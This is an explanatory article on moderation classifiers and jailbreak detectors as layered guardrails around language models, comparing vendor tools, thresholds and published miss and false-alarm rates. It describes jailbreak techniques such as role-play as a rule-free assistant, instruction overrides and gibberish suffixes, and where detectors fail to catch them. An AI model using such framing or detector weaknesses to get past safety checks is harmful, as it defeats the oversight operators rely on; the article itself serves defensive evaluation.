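# Content moderation and jailbreak detection as layered guardrails for language models

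## The two checks and the kinds of request each is meant to catch

Content moderation and jailbreak detection are two automatic checks that developers place around a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Content moderation scores the subject matter of a text for violence, hate, self-harm and other categories of harm. Jailbreak detection flags attempts to manipulate the model into ignoring its safety rules. Many applications run both checks on each request so that one might catch what the other misses. Whether this works depends first on which requests each check is meant to catch, and these overlap less than one might expect.

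Both checks are guardrails, which are checks outside the main language model that can block, flag or pass a request or an answer. When several guardrails protect the same system, each one is a layer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, that guardrails don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A developer can therefore put a guardrail around a model that another company trained.

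### One request, from user to answer

OpenAI's guardrails software library shows a typical arrangement. Its overview page, *Guardrails*, lists moderation and jailbreak detection as separate built-in checks. A developer replaces the ordinary OpenAI client with one that runs the chosen checks on every call. The library's *Quickstart* sorts the checks into three stages.

Suppose a user types a question into a shop's customer-service chatbot. The preflight stage checks the text before the model is called. Moderation can run here, as can a filter that masks personal data. The text then goes to the model and, in parallel, to the input stage, where OpenAI puts jailbreak detection. Running these in parallel shortens the user's wait, but the model may already be writing an answer when the jailbreak detector returns its result. The output stage then checks what the model wrote, and if no check flags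 a problem, the user sees the answer.

A developer can use one of these stages or all three, and can move checks between them. OpenAI's sample configuration puts moderation in the input stage, alongside a filter for web links. According to its moderation guide, OpenAI can also score a request and its answer in a single call, so the same classifier can check both.

When a check fires, the library raises an exception, which interrupts the program, and the developer decides what happens next. In OpenAI's example, the application reports that a guardrail blocked the message and keeps the message out of the stored conversation so that it isn't sent back to the model on every later turn. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak detector, describes a simpler design in which the guardrail finishes first. The system then sends allowed requests to the model and answers blocked ones with a fixed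 fallback message, without calling the model.

A guardrail can also fail to run, for instance because the configuration names a model that does not exist. By default, OpenAI's library reports such a check as not triggered and continues, so an application configured with two layers may be running with only one. The developer has to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead.

There is a further barrier inside the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a request worded so as to get a model to give an answer its safety training would refuse. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account from September 2026 of the safeguards around its Astra model, the company describes a combination of refusals that the model learns in post-training (the later phase of training, which shapes how a model responds), classifiers at the level of the whole system, and detection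 of abuse offline. Refusal training is not a guardrail, since it does not sit outside the model, but a harmful request has to get past it all the same. Wang and colleagues write this into their definition of a successful attack. For a guardrail that inspects the request P, where R is the model's response and G the harmful goal, the attack succeeds when

Assess(P) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = True.

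An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the request through and the model then produces something that a judge rates as meeting the harmful goal. Either the guardrail or the model can stop the attack on its own.

A guardrail layer can miss a harmful request or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. For jailbreak attempts, Wang and colleagues call the miss rate the "Pass Guardrail Rate". They distinguish it from the attack success rate, which counts only the attempts that also draw a harmful answer from the model. An attempt that passes the guardrail but is refused by the model counts toward the pass rate and not the success rate. Anyone who reads only the success rate may therefore credit the guardrail with stopping attempts that the model refused.

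Many guardrails score a text and flag it when the score reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *SelfGrader* treats the choice as minimising the probability that an attack succeeds plus the probability that the guardrail flags a harmless request. This gives both errors equal weight, but operators can weight them differently. The operator of a bank's chatbot would presumably choose a different threshold from the operator of a writing tool for crime novelists.

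### Subject matter and manipulation

A moderation classifier is a guardrail that scores text against categories of harmful content. OpenAI's classifier has 13 categories. One of them, "illicit", covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example. The category definitions describe what a text contains, and none of them mentions tricks for getting a model to answer.

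A jailbreak detector is a guardrail that looks for manipulation in a request, whatever its subject. The manipulation is often adversarial framing, which is a story, role or argument used to make a harmful request seem acceptable. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation page for the library's detector, describes it as focused on "adversarial intent to elicit restricted outputs, not on general harmful content itself". The page lists attempts to override the system's instructions, requests to play an unfiltered character and appeals to exceptional circumstances. The Python edition of the page also lists fictional framing.

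OpenAI does not intend the jailbreak detector to catch harmful or illegal requests that lack adversarial framing, and its documentation leaves those to moderation. For example, OpenAI classes a plain request for bomb-making instructions as harmful but not a jailbreak, so the detector should let it through. Passing the detector is therefore no evidence that a request is harmless, which is why OpenAI advises developers to use moderation as well.

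One model can run both checks. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small classifier that checks a text for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass, then applies fixed rules to decide whether the text is safe. Using a single model saves computing time, but one misleading text could make both results wrong.

### Four kinds of request

If content and framing can vary separately, there are four combinations. The grid below shows a programming question and shoplifting, each with and without adversarial framing.

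| | No adversarial framing | Adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | A user asks how to kill a Python process. *Neither check should fire.* | A user orders the model to play an assistant that has no rules, then asks how to kill a Python process. *Only the jailbreak detector should fire.* |
| **Harmful content** | A user asks how to shoplift. *Only the moderation classifier should fire.* | A user orders the model to play an assistant that has no rules, then asks how to shoplift. *Both checks should fire.* |

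The Python question comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open moderation tool from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper uses it to illustrate exaggerated safety, where a model declines to help because the wording sounds violent. "Killing" a process just means stopping a program, so a moderation classifier that reacts to the verb would raise a false alarm.

Rao and colleagues built their dataset along the same two lines. They call a request "vanilla" if it is direct and "adversarial" if it uses jailbreak tactics, and they label each as benign or harmful. Of the synthetic prompts in their training set that have no paired answer, 10,451 are direct and harmful, 3,086 direct and benign, 11,289 adversarial and harmful, and 11,411 adversarial and benign. Harmless requests that use jailbreak tactics thus slightly outnumber real jailbreaks, so a classifier trained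 on this mix cannot do well by treating every odd role-play as harmful.

These harmless requests with adversarial framing are hard to score. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), which draws on a sister dataset, describes them as prompts that look like jailbreaks but carry no harmful intent. According to OpenAI's list, the jailbreak detector should flag some of them. The documentation's example of a flagged text tells the model to drop its instructions and answer without censorship, but contains no harmful subject. Under the labels of Rao and colleagues, the same text could well count as benign, and the flag would then be a false alarm even though the detector did what OpenAI built it to do. OpenAI's benchmark does not resolve this conflict, because its harmless conversations all come from prompts labeled both benign and non-adversarial.

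Which view is right depends on what the operator wants to stop. If the aim is only to prevent harmful answers, a flag on the Python question inside a role-play is a nuisance. But a user who has just told the model to play an assistant without rules may ask for something harmful in the next message. OpenAI's detector considers up to ten recent turns by default to catch attempts that build up gradually. An early flag may therefore be worth having, even though it will annoy some people who were only playing.

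"Harmful content" has to mean content that the operator prohibits, which varies between operators. The sample configuration in OpenAI's library checks only for hate and violence, so an application using it would presumably let through a question about shoplifting. The classifier's categories can also be broader than any sensible prohibition. OpenAI defines "violence" as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and its guide shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. Such a flag identifies the subject of the content but doesn't establish whether anyone asked for something harmful.

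### Where the two checks overlap

Only harmful content with adversarial framing should trigger both checks. Coverage there is redundant, so if one layer misses a request, the other may still catch it. In the two cells where only one check should fire, coverage is complementary, meaning that each layer catches requests outside the other's purpose. This widens the range of requests the system can stop, but it doesn't give any one of those requests a second guardrail to get past. If the moderation classifier misses the plain question about shoplifting, the jailbreak detector should also let it through, leaving the model's refusal training and any checks on the output.

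That may be tolerable for plain requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on obvious harmful requests, which models with safety training would probably refuse even without a guardrail. Adversarial framing is designed to get around those refusals, so the second guardrail is most useful against it, but also least certain to work. Rao and colleagues found that the open moderation tools they tested did decently at spotting harm in direct requests but struggled with adversarial ones. A moderation classifier should catch the shoplifting question inside a role-play, but the role-play may make this less likely.

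Defence in depth, the practice of placing several barriers before a harm so that one failure does not let it through, is much older than language models. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the linked trench systems of the French and German armies in the First World War. Engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the imagery during the Second World War, as "lines of defense". The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later set out five successive levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. Its *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) calls the independence of the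 levels "a key element". The best-known picture of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed over some ten years and, according to Larouzee's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), under the direct influence of John Wreathall. Reason's *Human error* (2000) likens each barrier to a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

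*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarises, for medicine, a version of the model in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. A person who keeps rewording a request until it gets through is not relying on chance in that way. A closer parallel is the set of hazards that the IAEA singled out as able to impair several levels of defence together, which were fire, flooding and earthquakes. Adversarial framing may be a similar hazard, since wording that gets a request past the language model's refusals can also make the harm in it harder for a moderation classifier to recognise.

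## How a content moderation classifier reaches its verdict

Whether adversarial framing can hide the harm in a request depends on what a moderation classifier measures. The procedure itself is short. The application passes in a text, the classifier assigns a score or a severity level to each category of harm, and software compares each value with a threshold. With s for the score in a category c and t for that category's threshold, the usual rule is:

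flag the text if s(c) ≥ t(c) for at least one category c; otherwise let it pass.

This rule checks each category's score against the threshold separately. Reaching the threshold in one category is enough for a text to fail, but a text that falls just short in five categories passes because the scores aren't added together.

### Scores and severity levels

OpenAI and Microsoft both offer classifiers with fixed categories, but their numbers mean different things. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a classifier based on GPT-4o. For each of 13 categories, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI calibrated to reflect how likely the text is to match that category. It also returns one overall flag.

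OpenAI's *Moderation* uses the war-film frame mentioned earlier as its worked example. The frame is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. The other eleven scores are all below 0.003. The guide doesn't give the threshold for flagging. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports an image that was flagged for violence at 0.35. So the threshold is apparently not a uniform 0.5, and it may differ between categories.

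If the classifier is well calibrated, about 86 of every 100 texts that score 0.86 for violence match the category. The score measures confidence that a text matches, not how severe the text is, so a mild but unmistakable fight scene can score higher than a serious threat in ambiguous words.

The content filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service grades text as safe, low, medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A text can fall into several of these categories, as Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* explains. The operator chooses the lowest severity that the filter should flag. The default is medium in all four categories, for both requests and answers, so low-severity text passes. A blocked request returns an error that identifies the category.

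The "low" setting blocks the most text because it flags everything from low severity upwards, yet Microsoft labels it the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. These labels appear to be swapped. Microsoft's *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"*, a reference page for developers, describes "low" as the strictest setting, which matches how the filter works. An operator who relied on the labels alone could choose the opposite of the protection they intended.

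### One text at two thresholds

Suppose a crime novelist asks a chatbot to describe a detective finding a body. The scores below are invented, but they use OpenAI's categories.

| Category | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.62 | Flag | Pass |
| Violence/graphic | 0.31 | Pass | Pass |
| Illicit/violent | 0.06 | Pass | Pass |
| Self-harm | 0.03 | Pass | Pass |
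| Nine other categories | below 0.02 | Pass | Pass |
| **Verdict** | | **Flag** | **Pass** |

The text and the scores are the same in both columns, and only the operator's choice of threshold changes the verdict. For a writing tool, 0.7 looks better, but using it for every category could let through other harmful requests. If another user asked how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the request scored 0.58 for "illicit", a threshold of 0.7 would allow it. The operator could avoid this by using 0.7 for violence and keeping 0.5 for illicit advice.

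OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that custom thresholds may need recalibrating. If an upgrade raised the score of the novelist's request from 0.62 to 0.72, the writing tool would start blocking it even though its threshold hadn't changed.

### Language models that apply a written policy

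A developer who uses OpenAI's or Microsoft's standard categories can change the thresholds but not the definitions. With Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, the developer instead puts the policy into the prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the latest version, Llama Guard 4, a language model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

The prompt for Llama Guard 4 starts with an instruction to check for unsafe content. It then lists the prohibited categories (by default 14, coded S1 to S14), and the developer can add a description of each. The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to assess only the last message. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the codes of the violated categories. To check a chatbot's answer, the developer must include the user's request too, because whether the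 answer is harmful can depend on the request.

A score can still be derived for a verdict of this kind. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for an earlier version, the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score, which the operator can compare with a threshold. This gives one score for the whole text, whereas OpenAI's classifier gives one for each category.

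NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) documents a model with 4 billion parameters that NVIDIA made by further training Google's Gemma 3. The model can use a standard set of categories or a policy that the developer supplies. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks about dietary supplements for lowering cholesterol. This request would be unsafe under the default policy but safe under a custom policy that permits general health advice.

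With a custom policy, the model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. NVIDIA's own results for this are mixed. On COSA, a benchmark that tests custom policies, reasoning raised the score for a game-development setting from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. An operator with an unusual policy may want to test the model with and without reasoning on its own examples.

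Reasoning also creates a new way for the check to fail. NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails software, warns that a guard model can reach its token limit before it reaches a verdict. The software typically treats the resulting empty output as unsafe, so a harmless request may fail because the limit was too low. OpenAI's guardrails library, by default, lets the request continue when a check fails.

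### What counts as violence

OpenAI's definition covers anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for fiction. The classifier flagged the war-film frame even though film violence is usually staged. A hypothetical death also fits the definition, since a text can depict a death that never happened. But a particular hypothetical might not score high enough to be flagged, because the classifier learned from examples and may not follow the definition exactly.

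Microsoft's definition of violence covers language about "physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill someone or something", and descriptions of weapons. It includes fiction, but a violent scene that doesn't glorify or endorse the violence is only low severity. Mentions of death "at low intensity" are also low severity. Microsoft doesn't mention hypothetical deaths, but a brief, undramatic one would probably be rated low too. Such a text should pass at the default threshold.

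Medium severity includes graphic depictions, requests for instructions on how to hurt people, and historical references to genocide, even those that don't endorse it. If these definitions are taken literally, the default filter would let through a murder in a novel and block a pupil's question about the Holocaust. But Microsoft also lists history and education among the contexts in which violent terms are safe, so the definitions alone don't show how the filter will treat such cases. A school that planned to use the filter would need to test some of them.

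Meta's nearest category is "Violent Crimes", which covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses the commission of violent crimes". A depiction, story or hypothetical does not count merely because someone dies in it. But the word "excuses" is open to dispute, since an essay arguing that a certain killing was justified might qualify. A sample prompt for NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* lists "Violence" without defining it, so the model relies on whatever meaning it learned in training.

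Two classifiers can therefore disagree about a death in a thought experiment, such as the trolley problem, while each applies its own definition correctly.

### Where the method breaks

A moderation classifier checks only for the harms on its list. Llama Guard's default list includes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections, and OpenAI's has no category for any of them. The question about how to shoplift fits OpenAI's "illicit" category but doesn't clearly fit any of Azure's four. A low score in every category therefore means only that the text doesn't seem to contain a listed harm. A zero can also mean that the classifier didn't check for that harm. When OpenAI's classifier receives an image without text, it returns 0 for hate, harassment and the other text-only categories.

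Developers can add a missing harm to a policy for Llama Guard or Nemotron, but this doesn't help when a harmful request is worded neutrally. For example, a courier and a burglar might both ask, in the same words, when the family at number 12 usually leaves for work. A threshold low enough to flag the burglar's question would also flag many harmless requests like the courier's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that guard models detected far fewer requests whose harmful purpose was implicit than requests that were openly harmful.

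A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text because it contains violent words, as in the question about how to kill a Python process. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in April 2026, reports that the word "elimination" in a maths query triggered flags for self-harm and violence, though one forum report can't show how common this is. OpenAI notes that even a chatbot's refusal may be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

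Training can reduce a classifier's dependence on single words. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes filling sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object, such as a black blanket. The company used the sentences about groups as hateful examples and those about objects as safe ones, so the classifier had to learn from the whole sentence. For an earlier version of the classifier, 69,000 synthetic examples raised a measure of accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, which still left many errors.

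Meaning can also depend on earlier messages. If a user asks "How much of it would be fatal?" after describing a cat that had chewed a lily, the user is probably a worried owner. If the previous message was a complaint about the neighbour's cat, the user may want to poison it. A classifier that receives only the latest message cannot distinguish these cases. Meta's prompt for Llama Guard 4 can include earlier turns as context, although the verdict applies only to the last one. An earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Content Safety, accepts only a single text input and an optional image, according to NVIDIA. To give such a model the context of a conversation, a developer has to put the relevant turns into that one text.

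### How often individual models are wrong

Published accuracy figures often don't show how many harmful requests a classifier misses. OpenAI's information sheet is dated June 2026 but reports tests from September 2024, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision and recall change as the threshold moves. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. OpenAI reports 0.875 for violence, 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Each area covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't show the miss rate at the threshold OpenAI uses.

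NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5 classified requests with an accuracy of 0.86 on the WildGuard test set, 0.85 on Aegis 2.0 and 0.85 on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, so roughly one verdict in seven was wrong. Neither these figures nor the accompanying F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, separate misses from false alarms.

On MM-SafetyBench, another of NVIDIA's test sets, which pairs text with images, the model had an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.71. If every item in the set is harmful, accuracy is the share that the model caught, and precision is 1 because no flag can be wrong. F1 should then be 2 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.55), or 0.71. That matches NVIDIA's figure and suggests a miss rate of 45%, far worse than the model's scores on the other sets would suggest.

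NVIDIA measured false alarms on three general benchmarks, assuming that everything in them was safe. The model flagged 3% of MMMU (exam questions), 6% of DocVQA (document scans) and 0.1% of AI2D (science diagrams). This material is probably easier to classify than requests from novelists or history students, but flagging 6% of ordinary documents would still be a nuisance in an office.

NVIDIA's catalogue lists results from Meta's in-house test of Llama Guard 4 as a filter on answers. In English, the model caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. A weakness of both this test and NVIDIA's is that the developer tested its own product.

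Richard Young compared ten openly available models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). He tested them on 935 harmful and 510 harmless English prompts. He took prompts from JailbreakBench and three other public collections, and added his own. The table shows error rates, calculated by subtracting his accuracy figures from 100%.

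| Model | Developer | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Meta | 42.4% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 50.1% | 34.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | NVIDIA | 55.2% | 10.2% |
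| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 67.8% | 4.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | Community version | 95.5% | 0.6% |

A classifier can lower its miss rate by flagging more prompts of every kind, without getting better at telling harmful from harmless. LlamaGuard-3-1B missed far fewer harmful prompts than the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts flagged exceeded the share of harmless prompts flagged by about 22 percentage points for the small model and 19 for the large one, so most of the difference between them could come from the small model's greater tendency to flag any prompt. Qwen3Guard-8B, with a gap of 73 points, separated the two groups better.

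The miss rates may also be overstated for some models, because the benchmark seems to count an unreadable verdict as an error. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B recognised 49.9% of harmful prompts, but elsewhere in the paper he reports that it allowed only 12.5% of them. Unreadable outputs would account for much of the difference. A live system would block those requests if its software treated an unreadable verdict as unsafe.

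Other features of the test might make the models look better than they are. All of them did worse on Young's own prompts than on the published ones, perhaps because the published prompts were in their training data. The gap may also reflect the mix of prompts, since nearly all of his own were harmful while the published sets included many harmless ones. He tested only single messages. He left out commercial services such as OpenAI's because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and the ten models did not include Llama Guard 4 or Nemotron 3.5.

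About three quarters of the harmful prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks. Young counts a model as wrong whenever it passes one of these prompts, but a jailbreak may contain only manipulative framing, which a moderation classifier should pass. Some of the misses in the table may therefore be correct verdicts on content.

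## How a jailbreak detector reaches its verdict

A jailbreak detector needs evidence that a user is trying to manipulate the model. It can't work from a list of harms, because the same role-play can surround a question about a Python process or one about shoplifting. Developers have instead used the predictability of the text, its similarity to known jailbreaks, and its classification by a second language model.

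### Perplexity checks

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for random characters, so it can help detect automated attacks, some of which produce strings that look like gibberish.

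*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of a perplexity filter. The filter caught every prompt that one such attack generated. It also correctly passed every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that are worded plainly and so are not jailbreaks. But it flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, and attackers who took it into account could often get past it.

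NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks of this kind in the company's NeMo Guardrails software. Both use GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, to compute perplexity.

The prefix and suffix check looks for gibberish at either end of a text. Suppose a request has 380 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 15, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole request is only about 20, because the formula averages over all the tokens. NVIDIA's check therefore measures the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately, and flags the text if either value exceeds 1,845.65.

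NVIDIA reports that this threshold catches 49 of 50 prompts from a well-known automated attack, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so it was bound to catch nearly all of them. The detection rate therefore doesn't show how well the threshold works on new attacks.

The length check divides the length of a text by its perplexity and flags results above a default threshold of 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, which is almost the opposite of gibberish. In NVIDIA's data the median result was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other texts, presumably because many jailbreaks that people write by hand are long and fluent. But the two groups overlap a great deal, and the highest result, 3,418.62, came from a text labeled harmless. At the default threshold the check catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags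 7% of harmless texts. NVIDIA found that many of the false alarms looked like system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. It also warns that both checks raise many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

More recent tests confirm that perplexity catches unreadable attacks and little else. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that scores a text section by section, using twelve families of jailbreaks and four open chat models. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the check caught an average of 12% to 25% of attacks across the families, depending on the chat model. For one family that relies on odd-looking text, it caught every attack on three of the four models. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests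 on manipulative emails, the method worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones.

### Embedding classifiers

A detector can also learn from examples of readable jailbreaks. NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, which was trained this way, first uses an embedding model to turn the request into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the embedding. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, and the forest combines the trees' results into a label, jailbreak or not, and a confidence score.

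The design comes from two NVIDIA researchers, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They used 100 trees and trained each on a different random selection of the examples. They also tested a simpler method that finds the most similar prompt in a database of labeled examples and copies its label. That method had an F1 score of 0.79 on their test set, against 0.83 for the best forest. The small difference suggests that detection depends mostly on how closely a prompt resembles known examples.

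Their data contained 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Most came from a collection of prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered from places where people share jailbreaks, and software generated another 126. Galinkin and Sablotny trained on 80% of the data and kept 20% for testing. They also tested on two public datasets and compared the forest with PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta.

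| Test set | Forest: miss rate | Forest: false alarm rate | PromptGuard: miss rate | PromptGuard: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test set | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 18.7% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three, and the forest did very well on it. But JailbreakHub also comes from Shen and colleagues, so its prompts may closely resemble or even repeat the training data. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to a chatbot, the forest missed four out of five jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny think ToxicChat labels slightly too many prompts as jailbreaks, but this could hardly explain such a high miss rate.

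Another reason to doubt the JailbreakHub result is that NVIDIA may have tested the detector on prompts it had also used for training. The F1 scores and error rates in the paper imply that the test contained about 8.6 harmless prompts for every jailbreak. The model's catalogue entry, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists different training data from the paper, including a set of 5,721 harmless prompts and 666 jailbreaks, which is the same ratio. The entry calls this set WildJailbreak rather than JailbreakHub, so the match could be a coincidence.

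The catalogue entry also lists an error rate of less than 1% on the examples tested. This is consistent with the 4.4% miss rate because most of the examples were harmless and the detector rarely flagged those.

NVIDIA can retrain the random forest to detect new kinds of jailbreak fairly easily, since the embedding model doesn't have to change, but someone has to find and label examples first.

### Language-model judges

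OpenAI's guardrails library uses a language model as a judge to detect jailbreaks. For each check, the library sends the judge the latest message and up to ten recent turns of the conversation. The judge looks for the kinds of manipulation on OpenAI's list and returns whether it found a jailbreak attempt, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. The library compares this confidence with the threshold, which is 0.7 by default. The developer can also request a written reason, but OpenAI leaves this off by default and says detection is just as good without it.

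The judge model writes its confidence score as part of its text output, and the score is not always dependable. OpenAI warns that smaller models give noisier scores and may need a higher threshold. It suggests a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 if harmless but edgy prompts trigger too many flags, and about 0.6 to catch subtle attempts.

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the quality of its judge. When Galinkin and Sablotny used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, it missed only 9% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat but flagged 34% of the harmless prompts there and 72% of those in JailbreakHub. These false alarm rates are too high for a working chatbot.

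### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI has tested four newer models as judges. It collected 18,673 attack conversations and 12,433 harmless ones, then drew a random sample of 4,000, half of them attacks.

| Judge model | ROC AUC | Precision at 0.90 recall | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.000 |
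| GPT-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.000 |

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like the area under the precision-recall curve, it doesn't show how the detector performs at any one threshold.

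The last column shows the share of attacks each model caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the threshold must be strict enough to flag at most 20 of the 2,000 harmless conversations. GPT-4.1 caught essentially all of the attacks under this limit, while GPT-4.1-mini, the default, caught none.

A recall of zero means that no threshold caught attacks while keeping false alarms within 1%, though GPT-4.1-mini may still catch some at its default setting. Recall can be zero if more than 20 harmless conversations share the judge's highest score, because any threshold low enough to flag an attack then flags all of those conversations too and exceeds the limit. A judge that mostly gives round scores, such as 0.9 or 1.0, would produce many such ties.

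With a looser limit, the default model is much more useful. Its precision at a recall of 0.90 is 0.968. In a sample with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the false alarm rate follows from the recall R and the precision P:

false alarm rate = R × (1 − P) / P = 0.90 × 0.032 / 0.968 ≈ 0.03.

GPT-4.1-mini can catch about 90% of attacks if the operator accepts false alarms on about 3% of harmless conversations. But at a recall of 0.95, its precision falls to 0.500, the same as if it flagged every conversation in the sample.

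Whether a 3% false positive rate is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are attacks. The judge catches 90 of the attacks and flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. More than three-quarters of its flags are wrong, even though its precision on the benchmark was nearly 97%.

There are several reasons to expect worse results in practice. Three-quarters of the attacks in the pool come from a single collection, so the benchmark mostly tests one style of attack. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into five turns, and a judge might partly be distinguishing between writing styles. Those prompts also contained nothing resembling a jailbreak, which makes false alarms less likely in the benchmark.

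The timing of the check may also matter. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, the testing software gives the judge the whole conversation at once by default. A live chatbot has to check each turn as it arrives, before an attack has fully developed. Checking every turn also gives the judge several chances to raise a false alarm in a long harmless conversation.

All four judges are models from 2025. Their successors may do better, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version shows that a developer can't assume one model's result will hold for another, even within the same family.

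### How the error rates change from test to test

The sudden drop in recall seen with GPT-4.1-mini, a language-model judge, also occurs in other kinds of detector. Tehabsim and colleagues mainly studied detectors that read signals inside the protected model, such as the activity of its layers. One of these, MTK, had an AUC of 0.942 for a particular family of attacks on Llama 2. At a false alarm rate of 5.4%, it caught 11% of those attacks. Lowering the threshold slightly raised the false alarm rate to 7.6% and caught all of them, because the missed attacks had nearly identical scores just below the first threshold. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average across all twelve families.

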